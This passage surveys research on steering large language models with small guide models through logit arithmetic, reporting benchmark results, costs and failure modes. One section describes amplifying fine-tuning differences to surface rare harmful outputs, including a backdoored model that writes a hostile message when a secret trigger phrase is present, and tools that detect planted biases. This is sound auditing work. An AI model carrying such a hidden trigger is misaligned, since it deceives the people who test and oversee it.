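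Zhang and colleagues used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to steer Qwen2.5-32B, an untuned model from Alibaba. The small model had been trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Their method, ThinkLogit, uses the proxy-tuning formula. In a second version, ThinkLogit-DPO, they first trained the guide further on 10,000 pairs of solutions to math problems, teaching it to prefer the correct solution in each pair to the incorrect one. In some pairs the large model wrote the correct solution and the guide wrote the incorrect one, and in others the reverse, so the guide learns both when to change the large model's output and when to leave it unchanged.

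The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over eight attempts.

| | Guide alone | 32B untuned | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO | 32B tuned on R1 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| Competition math, AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| Competition math, AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| Hardest problems from MATH | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
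| Graduate-level science | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| Programming | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |

ThinkLogit raised the untuned model's average score from 35.0 percent to 42.5 percent, a relative gain of 21.5 percent. ThinkLogit-DPO raised it to 43.5 percent, a relative gain of 24.2 percent. Direct tuning reached 60.2 percent, so ThinkLogit closed 30 percent of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, much less than proxy-tuning had closed for chat. But ThinkLogit beat both the guide and the untuned model on all six tests, which it could not have done by merely switching to the better of the two.

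The further training helped only in the area it covered, raising the average math score but lowering the programming score. It also required both kinds of pairs. On the AMC problems, the guide scored 62.2 without further training, 51.9 when trained only on pairs in which the large model was right, and 57.2 when trained only on the opposite kind.

Longer responses alone do not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested two other ways of lengthening the large model's responses: inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and putting an example of long reasoning in the prompt. Both produced longer responses, but accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes lower than the large model's accuracy on its own. With ThinkLogit, words associated with backtracking and checking became much more common, though the model sometimes pointed out contradictions that didn't exist or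 failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

Long reasoning also seems more sensitive to the control strength than chat. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tested other values of α on the AMC problems. Accuracy was 62.2 percent at α = 1, but 36.6 percent at 0.5 and 41.9 percent at 1.5, both below the untuned model's 57.2 percent. They also had to leave the first 100 tokens unsteered to avoid repetitive text. Without this warm-up, accuracy dropped to 50.9 percent. In the later version, they used α = 1 throughout and again found it best.

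A small guide can even improve a large model that already reasons well. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after a round of reinforcement learning and applied it to the tuned 32B model in the table's last column. The 32B model's scores rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025, although the guide alone reached only 30.0 and 23.8. With 30 problems per contest and eight attempts at each, the first gain is only four more correct answers out of 240, so it could easily be chance.

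*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula, with α = 0.5, to models that answer questions about images. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the guide, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on MathVision, a set of 3,040 illustrated math problems, rose from 38.4 to 40.8 percent. The guide itself scored 25.3 percent, barely above its untuned version's 25.1 percent. The large model can't have gained knowledge from such a guide, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guide's tendency to question a first answer.

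An informative experiment compared two ways of training the guide. One copy of a 2-billion-parameter model learned to imitate correct answers about spatial relations, and another was trained with reinforcement learning. Each copy was then used to steer a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Score alone | Score of the 7B model with this guide |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | – | 62.7 |
| 2B model trained by imitation | 61.0 | 62.5 |
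| 2B model trained by reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 66.3 |

The small model trained by imitation scored higher on its own than the one trained with reinforcement learning but was a worse guide, so a small model's own test score is a poor basis for choosing it as a guide. Imitation may have taught the small model answers that the larger one could already find, while reinforcement learning changed how it worked toward them.

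The gains did not extend to knowledge. On MMMU, which asks questions from many university subjects, each of three guides lowered the 32B model's score slightly, from 67.5 to 67.1. Reinforcement learning on the 32B model itself gave a lower score, 65.6. Results were less consistent for a 72B model, with 12 improvements and 3 declines across three guides and five tests.

### Guides from another model family

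The guide and the large model must share a vocabulary, which rules out most guides from other developers. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen guide improved models from three other families on math problems by up to 25.9 percentage points.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove the vocabulary mismatch by having each model predict the next byte instead of the next token. Every text is a sequence of bytes, with one byte per letter in English, so all the models then share a vocabulary of at most 256 entries.

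Getting byte predictions from a model trained on tokens is harder than it sounds. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". A small model called OLMo2-1B gives the continuation "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, because in its training data "world" was always a single token and never appeared in two pieces. The method therefore does the following for each new byte:

1. It lists every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, including sequences whose last token extends beyond it.
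2. It calculates the model's probability for each sequence.
3. It groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

For example, after "hypot", sequences leading to "hypothesis" and "hypothetical" count toward *h*, and those leading to "hypotenuse" count toward *e*. The list stays short because the text can be divided into tokens in only one way, except near its end.

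Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned version of OLMo2-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI.

| | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo2-1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Grade-school math (percent correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| Knowledge of 57 subjects (percent correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

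In math and general knowledge, the combination did far better than either model alone. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the small expert, which had one eighth as many parameters. The results show that one published pair of small models can be reused to adapt models from other developers. However, the comparison does not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of direct fine-tuning the method captures.

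### From steering to training

All these methods have to run the guide whenever the large model is in use. Two papers from 2026 describe methods that use a second model only during training, so the trained model can then run alone.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model then generates its own solutions and is trained on the log-ratio of the probabilities the small model assigns to them after and before its training. This took less time than reinforcement learning on the larger model and gave better results on competition math. The small model's training had already produced a useful direction of change, which the larger model would otherwise have had to reach by trial and error. Some stages of the small model's training transferred better than others.

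Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, address a different problem. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a model typically attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its correct and incorrect attempts. If all eight attempts fail, it learns nothing. Their method, PICO, then produces one more attempt with the help of a teacher, a model that has seen the correct solution:

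1. At each step, the program lists the tokens that the teacher ranks highest and those that the student ranks highest.
2. It keeps only the tokens on both lists and samples one according to the student's own probabilities.
3. If the finished solution is correct, it replaces one of the failed attempts.

PICO is related to DExperts but does not compare an expert with an anti-expert to choose tokens. Instead, the teacher determines which tokens are available, and the student chooses among them. This solved up to 80 percent of the problems on which every attempt had failed. The average score on six tests was 32.0 for a student with 4 billion parameters, compared with 27.9 under ordinary reinforcement learning, and 35.4 for one with 8 billion, compared with 31.8.

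The extra solutions helped less when the teacher wrote them alone. On four math tests, the 4B student averaged 33.8 with teacher-written solutions, 37.2 with jointly written ones and 32.7 without either. The student apparently learns more from a correct solution if it could plausibly have written it. The ThinkLogit-DPO results suggest something similar, since its guide also improved after training on the large model's own successes and mistakes.

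### Exaggerating a change to find its side effects

Fine-tuning can also introduce behavior that nobody intended, and if it appears once in thousands of responses, ordinary tests will probably miss it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses logit differences to make such behavior more common. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares a model before and after training and exaggerates the change:

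$$z^{\text{amplified}} = z^{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{after}} - z^{\text{before}})$$

The formula extrapolates to estimate how the model would behave if training had gone further in the same direction. Both models are the same size, so it doesn't carry fine-tuning over from a small model to a large one.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. Training on bad advice in one area can make a model's answers harmful in others. The tuned model gave a harmful answer to a question about an unrelated marital problem about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, the rate rose to one in 30, so a tester could find the problem with a few dozen samples instead of tens of thousands.

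The method can also reveal problems early in training, before they would otherwise appear. A version of OLMo 2 refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 attempts, both before a round of reinforcement learning and after the first 5 percent of it. By the end of the round, it complied once in 100 attempts. Amplifying the change from the first 5 percent by a factor of 20 made it comply once in 25 attempts.

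Goodfire also tested a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. Without the phrase, the model wrote its hostile message in one of 5,000 responses. Amplification raised this rate to one in 50, so a tester could discover the problem without knowing the phrase.

Goodfire stresses that amplification detects a behavior but cannot measure how common it is. The rates also depend on which answers a language model labeled harmful, and some of those labels look too strict. One answer labeled harmful suggested, "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving".

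α is also hard to choose, because the behavior stays hidden if it is too low and the text becomes incoherent if it is too high. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by not generating any text. The method runs both models on ordinary web pages, records which tokens training boosted most at each position, and counts which of these appear most often. A model trained on false claims about baking cakes, for example, gives a higher score to "cake" even on pages about something else. In tests on models with deliberately planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. It produces only a list of words, so someone still has to work out what behavior they point to.

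Other groups have built similar tools. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies logit differences to search for hidden behavior, and *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses them to recover passages of a model's fine-tuning data word for word. The second paper says that researchers in separate fields have repeatedly rediscovered this arithmetic under new names, and lists DExperts as an example.

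## Why use a small guide, and when does it do harm?

The DExperts formula works with guides of any size, and the largest ones Liu and colleagues tried were as large as the base model. But guides of that size lose much of their advantage, because a large model tuned on the desired kind of text can often write the text itself, without two other models running beside it. Small guides are useful because they take little compute to train and run, and because they need only the base model's predictions, not its weights.

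### Training costs

Liu and colleagues trained the DExperts guides on a single graphics processor. Training the toxic anti-expert took 18 minutes with 124 million parameters and 97 minutes with 774 million. Training the non-toxic expert took between 3 and 15 hours because it used nine times as much text. The sentiment guides were trained on far less text, which took about half a minute at the smallest size and three minutes at the largest.

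For larger models, hardware can be a bigger obstacle than time. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for trivia and math using four graphics processors for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but a cluster of 256 TPU chips for the version with 70 billion. A group without such a cluster could still tune the 7B model and use it to steer the 70B one. Training methods that need less hardware have narrowed this gap. *LoRA*, for example, freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. But guides can require even less, because anyone who finds a suitable published pair doesn't have to train anything.

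### Running costs

The computation needed to predict a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Two 7B guides therefore add about 20 percent to the computation for a 70B base model, and a little over 100 percent for a 13B model.

The measured delay was longer. A tuned 70B model took 55.7 seconds to write 512 tokens, while a proxy-tuned one took 88.2 seconds, 58 percent longer. With a 13B base model, the time rose from 16.4 to 41.6 seconds. The program ran the three models one after another, and a 7B model is less than ten times as fast as a 70B one. A pilot version of proxy-tuning that ran the models at the same time took about as long as a tuned model, but used three processors instead of one.

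DExperts had a similar overhead. The table gives the time for one continuation of up to 20 tokens, with GPT-2 Large as the base model.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large or DAPT, no guide | 0.094 |
| DExperts, two guides of 124M | 0.186 |
| DExperts, two guides of 355M | 0.240 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only, 774M | 0.248 |
| GeDi, one guide of 355M run twice | 0.276 |
| DExperts, two guides of 774M | 0.334 |
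| PPLM | 25.39 |

Even the smallest guides doubled the time, although together they have only a third as many parameters as the base model. The version with only a large anti-expert takes 0.248 seconds. The base model accounts for 0.094 seconds of that, and the anti-expert for about 0.086, judging by the time a second large guide adds. The remaining 0.068 seconds are probably spent truncating and combining logits. If this overhead is the same with the smallest guides, those two models take only about 0.024 of the 0.092 seconds they appear to add, and better code could remove much of the rest.

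Direct training costs more at the start but adds nothing afterward, so heavy use favors it. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model at two. Suppose someone could either tune a 70B model directly on $D$ tokens or tune a 7B guide on them and run it with its untuned version. The number of tokens after which the guides have used up the computation they saved is

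$$\frac{6\,(70-7)\,D}{2\,(7+7)} = 13.5\,D$$

With 10 million tokens of training text, that is 135 million tokens, including the prompts, because the guides have to read those too. A popular service would reach that total quickly, while a research group trying out an idea might never reach it.

### Does a larger guide steer better?

In the DExperts toxicity test, larger guides made the text more fluent than smaller ones did, but no less toxic. When steering sentiment, larger guides made no difference on neutral prompts but helped when the prompt's sentiment was the opposite of the target.

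| Size of each guide | Training time, both toxicity guides | Negative prompts continued positively | Positive prompts continued negatively | Perplexity, steering toward positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 3 h 3 min | 31.6% | 54.8% | 42.1 |
| 355M | 7 h 53 min | 33.2% | 59.8% | 43.2 |
| 774M | 16 h 12 min | 36.4% | 64.0% | 45.8 |

Here, unlike in the toxicity test, larger guides made the text less fluent. All sizes used the same control strength, α, so the effect may arise partly because larger guides steered sentiment more strongly and toxicity slightly less strongly. If so, a small guide with a higher α might match a large one on sentiment, but Liu and colleagues did not report that comparison.

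There is probably a lower limit. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, examined a guide with just 4 million parameters, which decides whether to accept or reject each token that a Llama or Mistral model proposes. They measured its uncertainty as *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i P(i)\,\log P(i)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the maximum is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The guide's entropy was close to this maximum at most tokens, on both everyday requests and safety tests, so most of its decisions were little better than guesses.

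### Steering a model without its weights

Some developers keep a model's weights private but let users see its token probabilities. Users cannot train such a model directly, but they can still steer it with a small guide. The guide's vocabulary must match the model's. Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, which makes this requirement easier to meet. The service also has to return enough probabilities and be able to continue an unfinished response.

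Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning with very limited access to the large model, a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They asked it 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial reply, so proxy-tuning could choose just one token per question. One token was enough to choose among A, B, C and D, and using only these letters also avoided the difference in vocabulary between GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 guides.

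To make the expert, they trained Llama 2 7B further on ten news articles retrieved for each question.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 28.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the articles | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, proxy-tuned | 56.5% |

The gain is about 80 more correct answers and is statistically significant. Although both guides were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the difference between them contained information that GPT-3.5 lacked. But the expert was trained on articles chosen for these questions, and one trained on general news would probably have helped less. Putting the articles in GPT-3.5's prompt would have been simpler, but Liu and colleagues do not report a comparison with that method.

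A related and more common form of access is a setting called *logit bias*. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation for it from OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI. The user supplies a number for a token, and the service adds it to that token's logit throughout the response, which changes the probabilities without revealing them.

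In principle, a user could apply the DExperts rule this way, because it also only adds numbers to logits. But the numbers change at every step, so the user would have to send a new request for each token. The service would have to accept enough entries, continue from a partial response, and truncate before adding the numbers.

Models with published weights pose none of these problems, but their users can also train them directly. The access argument therefore applies mainly to closed models whose probabilities are available to users. For open models, the case for a guide depends on cost and convenience.

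### How a weak guide misleads a strong model

Steering too strongly makes text worse even if the guide is good. At the strength Liu and colleagues chose for sentiment, steering toward positive text raised perplexity from 29 to 46. In their small trial of rewriting sentences, a strength of −4 turned "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" into a sentence in which the cats play with "rotten cereal". The new sentence is more negative but loses the original meaning.

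Weak guides also add noise, because the formula uses the ratio between the two small models even when neither has learned anything relevant. Suppose the base model is writing about tax law, which neither guide was trained on, and each guide's log-probabilities are off by about 0.3 in random directions. Errors that the guides share cancel, but independent errors leave the difference between them typically off by $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3$, or 0.42. An α of 2 doubles this to 0.85, enough to multiply or divide a token's probability by 2.3 through error alone. At α = 3.2 the factor is 3.9. Truncation removes implausible tokens but doesn't correct these errors among the plausible ones.

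Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, looked for such harm in *Nudging*, a related method that uses neither an anti-expert nor a ratio. Whenever the base model gives its top token a probability below 0.4, a small tuned model picks the token instead. Gan and colleagues combined nine models from three families and ran six tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four model pairs on 100 misleading questions and 100 grade-school math problems.

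| Base model | Guide | Questions: base alone | Questions: guide alone | Questions: guided | Math: base alone | Math: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | 58 | 48 | 48 | 11 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 1B | 58 | 46 | 45 | 11 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 1.7B | 40 | 48 | 40 | 32 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 50 | 47 | 32 | 67 |

Every guide helped with math, where untuned models often fail to give a usable answer. On the misleading questions, both guides lowered Llama's score, and none of the four guided models did better than its guide alone. A guide from Llama's own family also lowered its score, from 58 to 51. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but scores also fell on all six tests when Qwen3 1.7B guided the larger Qwen3 8B.

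Gan and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a guide would do harm. How often the guide's choice appeared among the base model's likely tokens did not predict success. But pairs in which the guide replaced more than about a fifth of the tokens tended to do worse, and the correlation between the share replaced and performance was significant on three of the six tests. Frequent replacement was apparently a symptom rather than the cause, because capping it at 15 percent made the results worse. With Qwen guiding Gemma, the cap lowered the math score from 54 to 46.

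Their remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities instead of replacing the token. The guide's weight depends mainly on its confidence relative to the base model's. On the full test sets, BlendIn raised scores by at most 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The results on the smaller samples are also uncertain. With Qwen guiding Llama, Nudging scored 3 percent on a sample of 100 safety prompts but 52 percent on the full set, a difference too large to be chance and probably due to a change in scoring.

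### Steering only where the base model is uncertain

A guide usually leaves the base model's top choice of token unchanged. When Liu and colleagues used proxy-tuning for chat, the top choice changed at only 14 to 25 percent of tokens, depending on the task. These changes were most frequent at the start of a response, but steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

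Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested several rules for deciding where to steer. Their guide was a value model, like the scorer in Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding, rather than an expert and an anti-expert. It rescored the base model's ten most likely tokens, but only at positions that met one of these conditions:

- The position was chosen at random.
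- It was near the start of the response.
- The model's attention had just shifted to more distant parts of the text.
- The base model's prediction had high entropy.

Steering at high-entropy positions worked best on both safety and everyday requests. The best results came from steering 20 to 80 percent of tokens. Steering more tokens either gave no further improvement or made the responses worse. The best entropy threshold was about 1, equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and was similar across models and tasks. Harmful requests made the base model less certain, so the same threshold led to more steering on those requests.

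Selective steering also let Hu, Zhang and colleagues raise the control strength and get better results than before. When the value model steered every token, a higher strength had lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models on everyday requests. This difference is what one would expect from a noisy guide, since steering fewer tokens leaves fewer chances for random errors.

In most of these tests, the value model was as large as the base model. In a further test, a 4-billion-parameter value model steered Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter one steered Llama 3.1 8B. Steering an even smaller share of tokens often worked best in that test. An automatic reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4o gave similar relative results on a selection of them.

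The method fails when the base model puts nearly all its probability on a harmful word, because entropy is then low and the method doesn't use the guide. Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. DExperts has a similar weakness because it truncates the base model's candidate words before steering.

### Steering only where the guide is confident

A guide isn't necessarily reliable where the base model is uncertain. Nudging used a guide only where the base model was uncertain, yet some guides lowered scores. Two further methods therefore check the guide's confidence.

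*CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on CoSec+, an existing method, to make generated programs more secure. In CoSec+, a small model trained on secure code proposes each token. CoSec+ accepts the token if the base model's probability for it, divided by the small model's, is above 0.3. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

This rule favors proposals from an uncertain guide. Suppose the small model gives a token a probability of 0.9, while the base model gives it 0.2. The ratio of the base model's probability to the small model's is 0.22, so the program rejects the token. If the small model is uncertain, it might propose a token that it gives a probability of 0.001 and the base model gives 0.0005. The ratio is then 0.5, and the program accepts the token.

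CoGate adds a check before this rule. The small model may propose a token only if its predictions are concentrated enough, judged either by its highest probability or by its entropy. The table compares both versions with CoSec+ and with LoRA training of the large model. The figures count tasks with at least one acceptable program in ten attempts. An acceptable program is one that works and, in the lower rows, is also free of a particular security flaw.

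| | Unsteered | LoRA training | CoSec+ | CoGate, highest probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Works at first attempt (%)** | | | | | |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 17.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoder 7B | 19.5 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.2 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| **Works and is secure, ten attempts (%)** | | | | | |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.6 | 37.7 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
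| StarCoder 7B | 29.6 | 31.7 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

Without the check, the guide made all three models less likely to write a working program at the first attempt. The check did not always fix this. With StarCoder, both versions stayed below the unsteered model, and the entropy version did worse than CoSec+. The evidence is stronger on the combined test of function and security, where the entropy version scored highest for all six base models that Hu, Luo and colleagues tested. The guide for the 14B model had only 1.5 billion parameters. They chose the confidence thresholds using separate problems from the same benchmark, which may have helped a little.

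An experiment on individual tokens supports the explanation. Hu, Luo and colleagues stopped StarCoder 7B partway through its programs, let either the guide or the base model determine the next token, and completed each version 25 times. With a threshold of 0.1 on the highest probability, the guide did more harm than good. It helped most at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 and was almost never active above 0.9.

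The benefit of the entropy check also grew with the sampling temperature. At 0.4 the check made little difference, because the low temperature had already concentrated the guide's predictions. At 1.0, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working, secure program for 26.4 percent of tasks on its own, 24.6 percent with CoSec+ and 33.7 percent with the entropy check.

Zhu and colleagues used a similar check, called TUSA, for their 4-million-parameter guide. TUSA multiplies the guide's confidence (0.69 minus its entropy) by a measure of how rare the proposed word is, so words such as "the" seldom trigger a review. It uses the guide to review a word only if this product is high compared with those of recent tokens, which skipped the review at about half of all steps.

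Judged automatically against a version that reviewed every token, TUSA won more often than it lost on overall preference in 14 of 15 safety comparisons. But the overall score is close to the average of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and the two often moved in opposite directions. For the Mistral models, harmlessness fell in eight of nine comparisons. With Mistral 7B v0.1 on one safety test, TUSA led by 36 percentage points on helpfulness but trailed by 5.5 on harmlessness. Part of the improvement therefore came from interfering less, which made it somewhat less safe. For the Llama models, however, harmlessness rose in five of six comparisons.

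None of these methods checks the confidence of the expert and anti-expert in DExperts. A useful check would have to detect when the two guides' predictions differ by accident, which a confidence test can do only indirectly.

### Training or prompting the large model instead

Extensive direct training usually beats steering. In Gan and colleagues' test, the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B solved 87 and 86 percent of the math problems, compared with at most 59 and 67 percent for the guided models in the table. Proxy-tuning closed only about half of the math gap between the untuned and tuned Llama 2 70B.

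Small training runs on the large model are less clearly better than using a guide. In the secure-code tests, LoRA training by the same procedure as the guide's security training changed the large models' scores only slightly, and CoGate's entropy version did better on the combined test. Zhu and colleagues found that TUSA beat ConfPO, which trains the large model on human preferences, on overall preference in 14 of 15 comparisons. Direct training seems to help most when a developer has plenty of good data and computation, which is also when the savings from a small guide matter least.

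For simple attributes, prompting is often the easiest option. In Ashok and Póczos's test, an instruction-tuned Mistral prompted for non-toxic or positive text scored higher on both tasks than an untuned Mistral steered by DExperts. A prompt needs no training data or second model, and a user can change it in seconds. Instruction tuning has made the problem that GeDi and DExperts solved much smaller.

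Prompting and steering can also work together. In the proxy-tuning tests on misleading questions, Liu and colleagues gave the small chat model a system prompt asking for safe and honest answers, which they found greatly improved chat models' results. The large untuned model received only the question, so the prompt influenced the steered output only through the guide.

### A fixed adjustment with no guide

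Cohen and colleagues tested an alternative that takes even less compute. They learned one number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers to the logits at every step. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant training about 128,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million in their LoRA baseline. No second model runs during generation, so the method adds almost no delay.

To learn the numbers for math problems, the program does the following:

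1. The model writes solutions to training problems, and the program checks the final answers.
2. The program picks random positions in the solutions and looks up the probability that the model gave to the token there.
3. If the solution is correct, that token receives a credit of 1 divided by its probability. If not, it receives nothing.
4. For each token in the vocabulary, the program adds up the credits and divides by the number of positions it picked.
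5. It adds a small constant, takes the logarithm and subtracts the average over the vocabulary.

Dividing by the probability corrects for the model picking some tokens much more often than others. The result of step 4 estimates how often a solution would be correct if the program inserted that token at a random position. Tokens with a high estimate get a boost at every position.

This raised Llama's score on 5,000 competition problems from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. The gain on grade-school math, from 33.9 to 34.8 percent, is within the margin of error. On graduate-level science questions the score rose from 22.2 to 28.9 percent, but that is only three more correct answers on a 45-question test. LoRA training with reinforcement learning did better. When the goal was shorter solutions, the fixed numbers cut the average length of Llama's solutions from 941 to 864 tokens, and LoRA training cut it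 to 466.

Cohen and colleagues found that the learned numbers mostly make the model more likely to use the layout of a good solution, such as mathematical symbols, digits and a clear ending, and less likely to restate the question or start teaching a lesson. Answers that the checking program could not read counted as wrong, so some of the gain may come from clearer formatting rather than better mathematics. A fixed adjustment cannot do much more than this because, unlike a guide, it ignores the preceding text and treats a word the same way in every sentence. The one Gehman and colleagues tested for toxicity had the same limitation.
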